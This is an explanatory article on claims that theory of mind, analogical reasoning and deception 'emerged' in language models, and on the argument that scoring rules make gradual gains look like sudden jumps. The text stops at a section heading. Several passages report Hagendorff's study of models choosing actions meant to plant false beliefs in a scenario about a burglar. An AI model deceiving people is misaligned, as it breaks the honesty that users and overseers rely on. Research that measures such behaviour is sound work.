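# Claims that psychological abilities "emerged" in language models, and the argument that such emergence is a measurement artifact

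## What do these papers say emerged, and what does the word mean?

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by predicting how a piece of writing continues. Researchers have tested them with experiments adapted from human psychology, an approach called machine psychology, and several have reported that a psychological ability "emerged" in newer or larger models. Other researchers doubt this, because the way a test is scored can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. How much this objection applies depends on what each researcher measured and what they meant by "emerged."

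Three studies in prominent journals are central to the dispute. The first concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or know. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that recent models could solve tests of this ability that models published before 2022 almost always failed. The journal PNAS published a revised version with stricter tests, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, in 2024.

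Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) reported in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, published in Nature Human Behaviour, that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most of the analogy problems they set. They concluded that GPT-3 had "acquired an emergent ability to find zero-shot solutions", meaning that it could solve kinds of problem it had not been directly trained on.

Hagendorff (2023) reported that the newest models could choose actions that would create a false belief in someone else, and that earlier models could not. PNAS published the paper, *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, in 2024.

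In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) still discuss theory of mind and deception under the heading of emergent cognitive capabilities.

### How a language model takes a psychological test

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are strings of characters that can be words, punctuation marks, or fragments with no meaning of their own. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine these probabilities. Training adjusts them over a huge body of text so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

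OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and the company trained the original version on more than 400 billion tokens. Developers usually then fine-tune a model, training it further to follow instructions or to give answers that human raters prefer. Two versions of a model with the same number of parameters can therefore behave quite differently.

A prompt is the text a user gives the model to continue. It may include a few solved examples ("few-shot" prompting) or none ("zero-shot"). The model's parameters stay fixed while it answers, so it keeps nothing from one test to the next unless the researcher leaves the earlier text in the prompt.

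Psychologists often test people with objects or pictures. A model that handles only text cannot see these, so the researcher has to describe the whole situation in the prompt. One classic test of theory of mind, which Josef Perner, Susan Leekam and Heinz Wimmer devised for children in the 1980s, uses a closed container whose label does not match its contents. It is a false-belief task, in which the test-taker must predict what a character who believes something untrue thinks or does.

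Kosinski (2023), in the preprint of *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, presents the container task as a story. A bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before. She reads the label but does not open the bag or look inside.

The model then has to finish two sentences, each in a separate trial. In the first, Sam opens the bag and looks in, and the model should complete "She can clearly see that it is full of" with "popcorn", which shows that it has kept track of the facts. In the second, Sam phones a friend, and the model should complete "she has just found a bag full of" with "chocolate", because that is what Sam wrongly believes is in the bag.

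Kosinski used unfinished sentences instead of open questions because he had hundreds of thousands of responses to grade. "What is in the bag?" can be answered in many different wordings, but the first word or so after "full of" is usually enough to identify the answer. He also used the words "popcorn" and "chocolate" equally often in the story, so that a model could not succeed by repeating the more common one. Each story came with true-belief controls, minimally changed versions in which the character's belief is correct. In one of them, Sam looks into the bag before she reads the label, so the right ending to the phone call becomes "popcorn".

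The other two studies needed a similar translation. Webb and colleagues adapted Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people study a three-by-three grid of shapes and choose the shape that belongs in the empty corner. They replaced the shapes with digits. If the rows read 3 5 7, then 1 3 5, then 5 7 and a blank, the missing digit is 9. This makes part of the work easier, because the model receives separate symbols and doesn't have to pick objects out of an image. People made errors at similar rates on both versions, which Webb and colleagues take as a sign that both use the same core reasoning.

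Hagendorff wrote scenes in which a burglar asks which of two rooms holds an expensive item, and the model must say which room it would point out. He argues that deceiving someone normally requires an intention and that language models have none, so the prompt supplies the goal by stating that "you" want to prevent the theft.

### Emergence as a threshold in scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) give the best-known definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they infer that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Size, or scale, covers the computation spent on training, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. As scale increases, the score on an emergent ability stays near the level of random guessing until some critical point, then climbs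 well above that level.

Arithmetic is a standard example. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until they reached 13 billion parameters. In LaMDA, a family of Google models built the same way at different sizes, scores rose at 68 billion. The threshold is therefore not fixed for a given ability, as Wei and colleagues note, and they add that better training data might lower it.

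Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, identify two features of emergence in this work. The first is sharpness, meaning that the ability seems to go from absent to present all at once, and the second is unpredictability, meaning that nobody can foresee the model size at which this will happen. Word in Context, a test of word meaning, illustrates the unpredictability. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a one-example version of the test, even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested.

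The basic definition of emergence, an ability that smaller models lack and larger models have, doesn't require the change to be sharp or unpredictable. Suppose a score rises in even steps from chance in the smallest model to near perfection in the largest. The smallest model lacks the ability and the largest has it, but anyone could have predicted the result by extending a straight line through the first few points. Such a finding is surprising when the curve stays flat and then rises steeply. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, list the basic definition and the sharp, unpredictable version as separate uses of the word.

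### "More Is Different"

Wei and colleagues trace their idea of emergence to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. They adopt a version in which emergence occurs when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". The word is older than the essay. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) find it in the work of George Henry Lewes in 1877.

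Anderson argued that scientists cannot explain how large collections of particles behave by simply extrapolating from the laws that govern single particles. He wrote that "entirely new properties appear" at each level of complexity, and that these need research of their own. Chemistry, biology and psychology each study such a level.

That argument does not require a sudden change, and Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) emphasise this in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, writing that "there is no requirement for discontinuity". They write from complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, and call a property emergent when the system has organised itself so that a new, shorter description predicts its behaviour and lets the scientist ignore the details underneath. In their example of fluids, someone can predict how water will flow using bulk quantities such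 as mass and pressure, without following the position and momentum of every molecule.

In a language model, the counterpart would be a compact structure inside the network that explains a behaviour without reference to billions of separate parameters. Krakauer and colleagues argue that test scores alone cannot show that such a structure exists. Water molecules are simple and alike, so any complex pattern in a fluid has to come from their interaction. Training, by contrast, adjusts every parameter of a language model to fit an enormous amount of human writing, so an impressive answer may just reflect that writing.

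Krakauer and colleagues see no emergence in a computer program that goes from useless to useful in a single step when its last component is added. They consider the model OthelloGPT closer to what they mean by emergence. Its developers trained it only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, although the experiment involved no increase in scale. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even about this case. Other researchers have described the supposed board model as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network uses it to choose moves is weak.

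They are also unconvinced by the comparison with phase transitions, such as water turning to ice, which Wei and colleagues use to describe the jumps they report. In physics, the experimenter typically changes one variable, such as temperature, but "scale" in a language model includes both a vast, varied body of text and billions of interdependent parameters.

### By-products of training, and newer releases

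Many researchers use the word more loosely, for anything a model can do without being trained to do it. Krakauer and colleagues count the study of analogy among these looser uses. Wei and colleagues also use the word this way when they call some abilities unpredictable partly because training did not explicitly include the tasks.

Rogers and Luccioni point out that "not trained for it" can mean two things. On the strong reading, the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned the ability. Nobody can check this for commercial models whose makers keep the data secret. Even for open models, they argue, no established method can trace an answer back to the evidence for it in the training data. On the weak reading, the data may have been full of relevant material without the developers knowing. In that case, they remark, training a language model becomes "a very expensive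 method to discover what data exists on the Web".

Kosinski clearly means something like the weak reading. He calls exposure to somewhat similar tasks "inevitable and central to our argument", because human writing contains many characters with mistaken beliefs, and a model that tracks those beliefs will predict the text better. Hagendorff likewise suggests that descriptions of deception in the training data contributed to what he found.

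Webb and colleagues lean towards the strong reading. They invented the digit problems for their study and say they are sure that GPT-3's training data contained no problems of that type. Rogers and Luccioni would not accept this as proof, since a new test item may still closely resemble something in the training data.

The weak reading is less trivial than their remark about the Web makes it sound. If learning to predict text is enough to teach a model to keep a character's beliefs apart from the facts, that is a real finding about training, whether the skill appeared suddenly or over several generations of models. But the version of GPT-3 that Webb and colleagues tested had also been fine-tuned on human feedback, and they think several factors contributed to its performance, so the ability may be a by-product of more than text prediction.

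In the remaining and simplest sense of the word, an ability "emerged" if the older models in a series failed a researcher's test and the newer ones passed. Hagendorff describes deception strategies as present in the newest models and "non-existent in earlier LLMs", and the abstract of the PNAS version (2024) makes the same contrast.

Newer models have often been larger, so a claim about release dates can be mistaken for a claim about scale. Kosinski lists three releases of the largest GPT-3 model, dated from May 2020 to November 2022, and a March 2023 version of ChatGPT, all at an estimated 175 billion parameters. If the estimates are right, parameter count cannot explain any difference in their performance. He lists the size of GPT-4, the most successful model in his study, as unknown.

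### What each study claims

The table sets a few words from each study against the four meanings.

| Study | A threshold in scale | A by-product of training for something else | Present in newer releases, absent in older ones | A new level of organisation inside the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosinski, theory of mind | In part: the ability changes "as LLMs grow larger and more sophisticated", but he calls the improvement "gradual" | Yes: "as a byproduct of LLMs' improving language skills" | Yes: "Smaller and older models solved no tasks" | In general terms: networks have "emergent properties that are not present in individual neurons" |
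| Webb and colleagues, analogy | No: only a forecast that "further scaling" will help with one kind of problem | Yes: "zero-shot (that is, without direct training)" | No: "earlier model variants also performed well in some task settings" | Left open: they ask about "some form of emergent relational representations" |
| Hagendorff, deception | In part: "a large enough number of parameters" as a possible explanation, but it is "difficult to define a threshold" | Yes: "emerged as a side effect of their language processing" | Yes: "non-existent in earlier LLMs" | No: the study "relies on behavioral patterns instead" |

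The by-product claim is the only one that all three studies make without reservation. None of them firmly claims that a new level of organisation emerged, and Kosinski's remark about neurons is too general to count as such a claim. The remark is part of a philosophical argument about whether a network can understand what its individual units do not. Rogers and Luccioni observe that emergence in this broad sense applies to most neural networks, including a small one that only sorts reviews into positive and negative.

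Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly target the threshold claim, which is that what models produce on particular tasks shows "sharp and unpredictable changes" as scale grows. They argue that the researcher's choice of score produces the jump, while the underlying outputs improve smoothly. Rogers and Luccioni find this measurement argument convincing, and they too apply it only to sharp and unpredictable emergence.

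A smooth curve is compatible with the by-product claim, because an ability that nobody aimed at can develop gradually. It also doesn't show whether a network has formed a new level of organisation. Berti and colleagues call an abrupt curve "neither necessary nor sufficient" for emergence as Anderson understood it.

Schaeffer and colleagues make their case for models within one family, which differ mainly in size. Kosinski and Hagendorff compare older and newer releases that also differ in size and fine-tuning, so the argument does not directly apply to their comparisons. Part of it may still apply, because "non-existent" and "solved no tasks" both mean that an ability was missing, and a score of zero can result from the scoring rule. Kosinski counts a task as solved only if the model answers all 16 of its prompts correctly, so a model that gets 15 right on every task scores the same as one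 that gets none.

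## How can the choice of score create a sudden jump?

GPT-3's multiplication results show the kind of curve in dispute. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave eight sizes of the model 2,000 problems such as 24 times 42, and counted an answer only if it was exactly right. Accuracy rose from 1.35% for the smallest model (125 million parameters) to 7.05% for the second largest (13 billion) and 29.2% for the largest (175 billion). The last thirteenfold increase in size added 22 percentage points, after the previous hundredfold increase had added fewer than six.

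Schaeffer and colleagues attribute curves like this mainly to the score. They also attribute them to tests with too few questions to detect small models' rare successes, and to model families with too few large models to fill in the curve.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden rise

The argument starts from the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. For a single token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows as the probability shrinks. In many experiments the loss has fallen smoothly as models got bigger, following a curve called a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues write it as

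loss(N) = (N/c)^a

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and a is a negative one. Because a is negative, a larger N gives a smaller loss. The formula is only an illustration, and the argument works for any loss that falls smoothly and predictably.

Undoing the logarithm turns the loss into the chance that the model gets one token right:

p(N) = exp(−loss(N)) = exp(−(N/c)^a)

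This chance rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long and that the researcher uses exact string match, a score of 1 if the output is identical to the target and 0 otherwise. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the chances multiply:

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L

The table works this out for c = 1 billion and a = −0.5, values picked only to keep the arithmetic simple.

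| Parameters | Loss per token | 1 token right (L = 1) | All 5 right (L = 5) | All 16 right (L = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% | 0.00001% |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 73% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 61% | 20% |
| 1 trillion | 0.03 | 97% | 85% | 60% |

Between 1 and 10 billion parameters, the chance of getting a single token right doubles. If the score requires 16 correct tokens, it barely changes over that range, then climbs from under 1% to 60%. The same arithmetic applies when 16 separate answers must all be right, as in Kosinski's rule for solving a task.

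Researchers usually plot these curves with model size on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the size by the same amount. On such a plot, the formula gives long answers the same curve as short ones, shifted to the right. With a = −0.5, a model needs to be 256 times larger to get 16 tokens right as often as a smaller model gets one right. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) derives the same kind of shift for answers with several parts. The one-token curve also starts flat, but at sizes below 1 billion parameters, outside the table. Requiring a long answer moves that flat stretch into the range researchers study.

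### Counting errors instead of perfect answers

Schaeffer and colleagues compare exact match with token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the model only ever makes substitutions, the average distance is

token edit distance(N) ≈ L × (1 − p(N))

This is linear in the error rate, so halving the chance of an error halves the distance. For the 16-token answer in the table, the average distance falls from 10.1 at 1 billion parameters to 4.3 at 10 billion, then to 1.5 and 0.5 at the next two sizes. The first step removes more than half the errors, but the exact-match score only reaches 0.6%. Real distances are somewhat higher because models sometimes write too many or too few tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues had no good way to predict how often this happens.

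Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that exact match could make small, accumulating improvements look like emergence. They doubted that this fully explained the jumps, because three tasks still showed them under scores that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in an appendix that these scores can also change abruptly. BLEU counts how many runs of one, two, three and four words the answer shares with a reference text, and if the answer has no matches at one of these lengths, the total score is zero. A perfect copy of the three-word reference "hello there general" scores 0 because it contains no run of four words. In Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations, a version of ROUGE fell sharply when the chance of an error per token rose from 5% to 10%.

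### The independence assumption

Multiplying the chances is valid only if an error in one token doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that this assumption "is not true". They keep it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

Errors that occur together weaken the effect. Suppose a model either carries out an addition correctly and gets all five digits right, or makes a mistake and gets all five wrong. If it gets each digit right 73% of the time, it also gets the whole answer right 73% of the time, not the 21% that the formula predicts. For this model, exact match would not penalise longer answers.

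The appendix adds the assumption that every token in an answer is equally hard, which Schaeffer and colleagues call "empirically false". It is badly wrong for multiplication. In experiments with two small open models, *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) found accuracy above 95% for the first and last digits of the product and around 10% in the middle. Uneven difficulty makes exact-match scores lower than the formula predicts. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting each of four digits right and a 10% chance on the fifth. The average is 78%, from which the formula predicts a 29% chance of a perfect answer, but multiplying the five actual chances gives 8%.

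Tokens also don't correspond neatly to digits. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, note that GPT-4 can write "123" as one, two or three tokens, so the probability of any one token sequence understates the chance of a correct answer. The formula explains why a score can stay flat and then rise while the loss changes smoothly, but it is too crude to predict a particular model's score on a particular test.

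### Choosing from a list of answers

Long answers cannot explain every jump. Wei and colleagues pointed out that some of their examples came from classification tasks, in which the model only has to choose one of the given options. Schaeffer and colleagues explain the jumps on these tasks with a different feature of the scoring.

Their example is multiple choice grade, which is 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, the grade goes from 0 to 1 when the probability of the correct option passes 0.5. The Brier score uses the probability itself. With two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, so lower is better. The table shows a single question as that probability rises from 0.40 to 0.60 in successively larger models.

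| Probability of the right answer | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice grade | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The grade stays at 0 as the model improves from 0.40 to 0.49, then rises to 1 with a change of 0.02. The Brier score falls a little at every step.

A test contains many questions, and their average score also jumps only if most of them become solvable at about the same model size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reported score in general as the share of cases in which some hidden, continuous quantity exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 0.50 probability of the right answer, the average probability rises from 0.40 to 0.60, and the individual questions form a bell curve around that average. If the standard deviation is 0.05, nearly all the questions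 cross the threshold at about the same model size, and the share of correct answers rises from 2% to 98%. If it is 0.20, they cross at different sizes, and the share rises only from 31% to 69%. The steeper curve also begins far below the 50% expected from guessing, while the published curves usually begin near the level of guessing.

Real models do show gradual shifts in probability. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) looked at how GPT-3 models of different sizes completed the sentence "6 times 4 is". The smallest models gave some probability to small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger ones favoured multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave the right answer a high probability. Marking the answers only as right or wrong would have missed the middle stage. Wei and colleagues found something similar in Google's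 LaMDA models on six tasks they counted as emergent. The loss on the correct answers improved at sizes where ordinary scores were still close to random. On three of the tasks, however, the loss curve also bent at the size where the score began to rise sharply, so the underlying progress was not perfectly even.

When a question has more than two options, whether the right answer is the most probable also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong ones. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a four-option question on which the right answer has a probability of 0.4. The right answer is the most probable if the model spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over the other three options, but not if it puts all 0.6 on one of them.

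The Brier score has the same problem. When a question has more than two options, researchers add up the squared errors for all of them. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4, the score is 0.48 when three wrong answers share the remaining 0.6 equally, and 0.72 when one of them has all of it. Lower scores are better, so the score can improve while the probability of the right answer stays at 0.4. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, warn against treating every fall in the score as progress on the task.

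### Too few questions and too few large models

A test can't detect differences smaller than one question. Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit the resolution and compare it to tossing a coin. After one toss, the observed share of heads can only be 0 or 1. After two, it can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and after F tosses it moves in steps of 1/F. Similarly, a test with 100 questions can't produce a score between 0 and 1%.

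This matters most for strict scores, because small models' success rates on them are so close to zero. In the first table, the model with 1 billion parameters produces a perfect five-token answer about seven times in a thousand. On a test of 100 questions it would score zero about half the time, and a researcher might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether. Its chance of a perfect 16-token answer is about one in nine million, so it would almost certainly score zero even on 2,000 problems, the number in the GPT-3 study.

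Hu and colleagues dealt with this by letting a model attempt the same question up to about 100,000 times, until it succeeded. They then estimated the success rate by dividing the number of successes by the number of attempts. They trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters and found success rates of around one in 100,000 in small models, rising steadily with size. They used the smaller models to predict the largest one's score on a programming test almost exactly. The method only works where random guessing scores zero, which rules out multiple choice. Hu and colleagues agree with Schaeffer and colleagues about resolution but reject the explanation from scoring because, they argue, a smoother score does not explain why exact match itself rises.

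The last factor is a shortage of large models. Brown and colleagues had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher family, which supplies several of Wei and colleagues' examples, has none between 7.1 and 280 billion. A gap like this can make gradual improvement look sudden. Someone who tested only the 1-billion and 100-billion models in the first table would see the five-token score go from 0.7% to 61% and miss the 21% in between.

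### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They showed each model two solved examples and then asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. They made three predictions:

- Token edit distance would improve smoothly on the very outputs that showed a jump under exact match.
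- A larger test would reveal successes in the small models even under exact match.
- Longer answers would lower accuracy roughly geometrically, as in p^L, and would raise the edit distance roughly in proportion to their length.

All three predictions held. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores showed the familiar flat line and then a steep rise, while edit-distance scores improved steadily. With more test questions, every model scored above chance on both tasks.

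Because only the scoring changed, the difference between the two curves must come from the score. The evidence that the underlying improvement is smooth is weaker. It rests on four models, the largest with 175 billion parameters and the next largest with 6.7 billion, so it can't show whether the edit distance fell evenly between those sizes or dropped suddenly.

The multiplication results from 2020 allow a rough check. Most of the products have four digits, so if the digits were independent, the fourth root of a model's accuracy would approximate its chance of getting one digit right. This comes to 34% for the smallest model, 52% for the one with 13 billion parameters and 74% for the largest. Between the last two models, the exact-match score quadruples, while the single-digit figure rises by less than half. But the single-digit figure still gains 22 points over that thirteenfold increase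 in size, compared with 17 points over the hundredfold increase before it. On this estimate, the scoring rule accounts for much of the jump but leaves some acceleration unexplained.

### Looking for jumps across BIG-Bench

The second test covered many more tasks and model families, using BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tasks contributed by many researchers, with a variety of scores. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that jumps caused by real changes in the models should appear under any sensible score, while jumps produced by the scoring should appear mainly under a few scores.

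To find possible cases of emergence, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used an existing measure called the emergence score. It divides the difference between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change in results from one model size to the next. Results of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 60% give an emergence score of 60, because the total rise is 60 points and the typical change is one point. A family that climbs evenly from 0 to 60% in four steps of 15 points has an emergence score of 4. Of the 39 scoring methods that BIG-Bench's contributors preferred for their tasks, at most 5 showed possible emergence by this measure.

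*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* also used cases of emergence that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, because a high emergence score only suggests a jump. These cases appeared under only 4 of the 39 scoring methods, and two of those methods, multiple choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used each score. If contributors chose multiple choice or exact match for most tasks, most of the jumps would appear under those two scores whatever caused them. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often applies several scores to the same task, and the other scores showed no emergence. The hand labels also involve judgement. Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks by whether performance stayed "near-random" before it rose, a standard they acknowledge is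 potentially subjective. In their analysis, emergence was proportionally most common among tasks tagged with analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic and mathematics came relatively low, so the dispute about scoring extends well beyond them.

Schaeffer and colleagues then took tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under multiple choice grade and rescored its outputs with the Brier score. LaMDA was the only model family whose outputs were available through BIG-Bench. The jumps disappeared. This is stronger evidence than the count of scores, because the tasks and models stay the same and only the score changes. It does not show that jumps in other models would also disappear, since Du and colleagues and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) both report sharp rises under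 continuous scores.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" adds that some jumps may be due to chance, because there are so many combinations of task, score and model family to check. It counts at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and about 10 model families, and puts the total at around a million combinations. Those figures actually multiply to 88,000, but that is still enough for a few combinations to look emergent by chance.

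### Creating jumps in image networks

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce emergence on purpose. They chose image-processing networks because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported abrupt new abilities in them.

One experiment used autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow middle layer and then rebuild it. As the middle layer got wider, the average error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues then invented a score that counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff. With some cutoffs, the same networks seemed to suddenly gain the ability to rebuild images.

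The other two experiments used all-or-nothing scoring. Scores for a family of small networks that recognise handwritten digits rose steadily when each digit counted separately, but stayed low and then rose sharply when a point required every digit in a set to be right. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, showed the same pattern on sequences of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

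In these experiments the researchers knew that the ordinary measure improved smoothly, so the jump could only have come from the score they substituted. This shows that a strict score is enough to create the appearance of emergence, but not that one did so in any particular language model. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

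## Did theory of mind appear suddenly in the false-belief tests?

Kosinski gave a model credit for a false-belief task only if it answered every part correctly. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same kind of rule to create artificial jumps in image networks. Kosinski's results look abrupt. In the PNAS version of his paper, older models solved none of the tasks, the November 2022 release of GPT-3 solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%.

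### The tasks and the scoring rule

Kosinski tested 11 models, from GPT-1, with 117 million parameters, to GPT-4. Six belong to the GPT-3 series. Davinci-001, davinci-002 and davinci-003 are successive releases of "davinci", OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model.

The study tested each model on 40 tasks. Twenty are like the popcorn story, in which a container is mislabeled. The other 20 involve a moved object. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. The model has to complete one sentence about where the cat is (the box) and another about where John will look for it (the basket). Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote new stories, to reduce the risk that the stories were in a model's training data.

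Each task starts from one false-belief story. Kosinski added three true-belief controls, in which, for example, the label is accurate or the character looks inside the container. He then reversed all four stories, so that the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" became a bag of chocolate labelled "popcorn". Each of the eight stories comes with two prompts, one about the facts and one about the character's belief. A model that guessed between the two possible words would get all 16 prompts right, and so solve the task, about once in 65,000 attempts.

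### The same models in successive versions

The test in the first version of the study, from February 2023, was much easier to pass. Kosinski asked six questions per task, three about a false-belief story and the same three about its reversal, and included no true-belief controls. *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023), the August revision, added these controls after the psychologist Tomer Ullman had written true-belief variants of two stories and davinci-003 had failed the variants. The table shows how the share of solved tasks changed.

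| Model | February 2023, no controls | March 2023, no controls | August 2023, with controls | Final version, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 (January 2022) | 70% | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| davinci-003 (November 2022) | 93% | 90% | 35% | 20% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) | not tested | not tested | 35% | 20% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | not tested | 95% | 90% | 75% |

When theory of mind seems to appear depends on which version of the results one reads. In the February version, davinci-001 solved about 30% of the tasks and davinci-002 solved 70%, so the big gain came with davinci-002, released in January 2022. The older models did not change between versions, but in the final version davinci-002 solved almost none of the tasks, and the big gain came with GPT-4, about a year and a half later.

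Kosinski also revised the stories themselves, partly at the request of reviewers. He reports that the new stories lowered davinci-003's score from 90% to 60%, and the controls lowered it further to 20%. GPT-4 lost only 20 points in total, which Kosinski takes as a sign that its answers are robust. All of that loss came from the stories about moved objects. GPT-4 solved all of those tasks in March and 60% of them in the final version, while its score on the stories about misleading labels stayed at 90%.

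Kosinski connects davinci-003's fall from 60% to 20% with superficial patterns in language, such as always answering as if the character were wrong. The fall could also come from the larger number of correct answers required once controls were added. Without controls, a task requires four correct answers, two for a false-belief story and two for its reversal. If davinci-003 solved 60% of these tasks and its errors were independent, it had an 88% chance of getting each answer right. At that rate, it would solve about 13% of tasks that require 16 correct answers, and it actually solved 20%. If the tasks without controls still had six questions, as in February, the expected figure is 26%.

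The controls could therefore have lowered the score this much simply by giving the model more opportunities to fail, even if true beliefs were no harder for it than false ones. The totals cannot distinguish the two explanations, which would require checking which of the 16 answers davinci-003 got wrong.

### From solved tasks to single answers

The same arithmetic can turn the final scores into rough estimates for single answers. If a model has a chance p of getting each answer right, and its errors are independent, then

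share of tasks solved = p^16

so p is the sixteenth root of the published score. The last row of the table below assumes instead that the models never miss a question about the facts, so that only the eight belief prompts can go wrong.

| | davinci-002 | davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 2 of 40 (5%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Chance per answer, all 16 equally hard | 83% | 90% | 98% |
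| Chance per belief answer, facts always right | 69% | 82% | 96% |

The share of tasks solved rises by 15 points from davinci-002 to davinci-003 and by 55 points from davinci-003 to GPT-4. The share of single answers that are correct rises by about the same amount at both steps, as the measurement argument would predict. The last step still looks large when measured by mistakes, though. On the equal-difficulty estimate, mistakes fall from 17 per hundred answers to 10, and then to 2.

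A score of zero is even less informative. With 40 tasks and 16 answers each, a model that gets 80% of single answers right would solve no tasks about one time in three, and a model that gets 85% right would do so about one time in twenty. *Making sense of transformer success* concludes from Kosinski's study that "Models with less than 100B parameters do not possess any ToM" (theory of mind). A score of zero under this rule doesn't support that conclusion.

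The February version is more informative about small models because its scoring rule was milder. Models with up to 6.7 billion parameters still showed "virtually no ability". If that means they solved none of the 40 tasks, their chance of getting any given answer right was probably below about 65%, again assuming independent errors. So the small models seem to have been weak at these tests, and the scoring rule did not hide a nearly complete ability.

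Kosinski does not describe his own results as a jump. He connects the gradual improvement with the models' growing skill in language.

### What average accuracy misses

Kosinski has a good reason to use the strict rule instead of the share of individual answers that a model gets right. A model with a fixed habit makes errors that cluster, and it can score well on average without keeping track of what anyone knows.

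Suppose a model answers all eight factual prompts correctly, and always answers the belief prompts as if characters believe labels and expect objects to be where they last put them. Its belief answers are right in the false-belief story and in the control where the label is accurate or nobody moves the object. They are wrong in the two controls where the character has learned the truth some other way. The reversed stories give the same results, so the model gets four of the eight belief prompts right and 12 of the 16 prompts overall.

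This model would average 75% accuracy but score zero under Kosinski's rule, and the zero better reflects its grasp of beliefs. A cruder model that always attributes a mistake to the character, even when the label is accurate, would get 10 of 16 right. Part of the 83% and 90% estimates in the table above could come from a habit like this, so they don't measure how well the older models tracked beliefs.

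Kosinski also argues that the tests measure a real ability because the 11 models' scores on misleading-label tasks and moved-object tasks had a correlation of 0.98. But several models scored zero on both kinds of task and GPT-4 scored far above the rest on both, and scores spread out like that almost guarantee a high correlation. A shortcut that works for both kinds of story would also produce one.

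### Comparing matched stories

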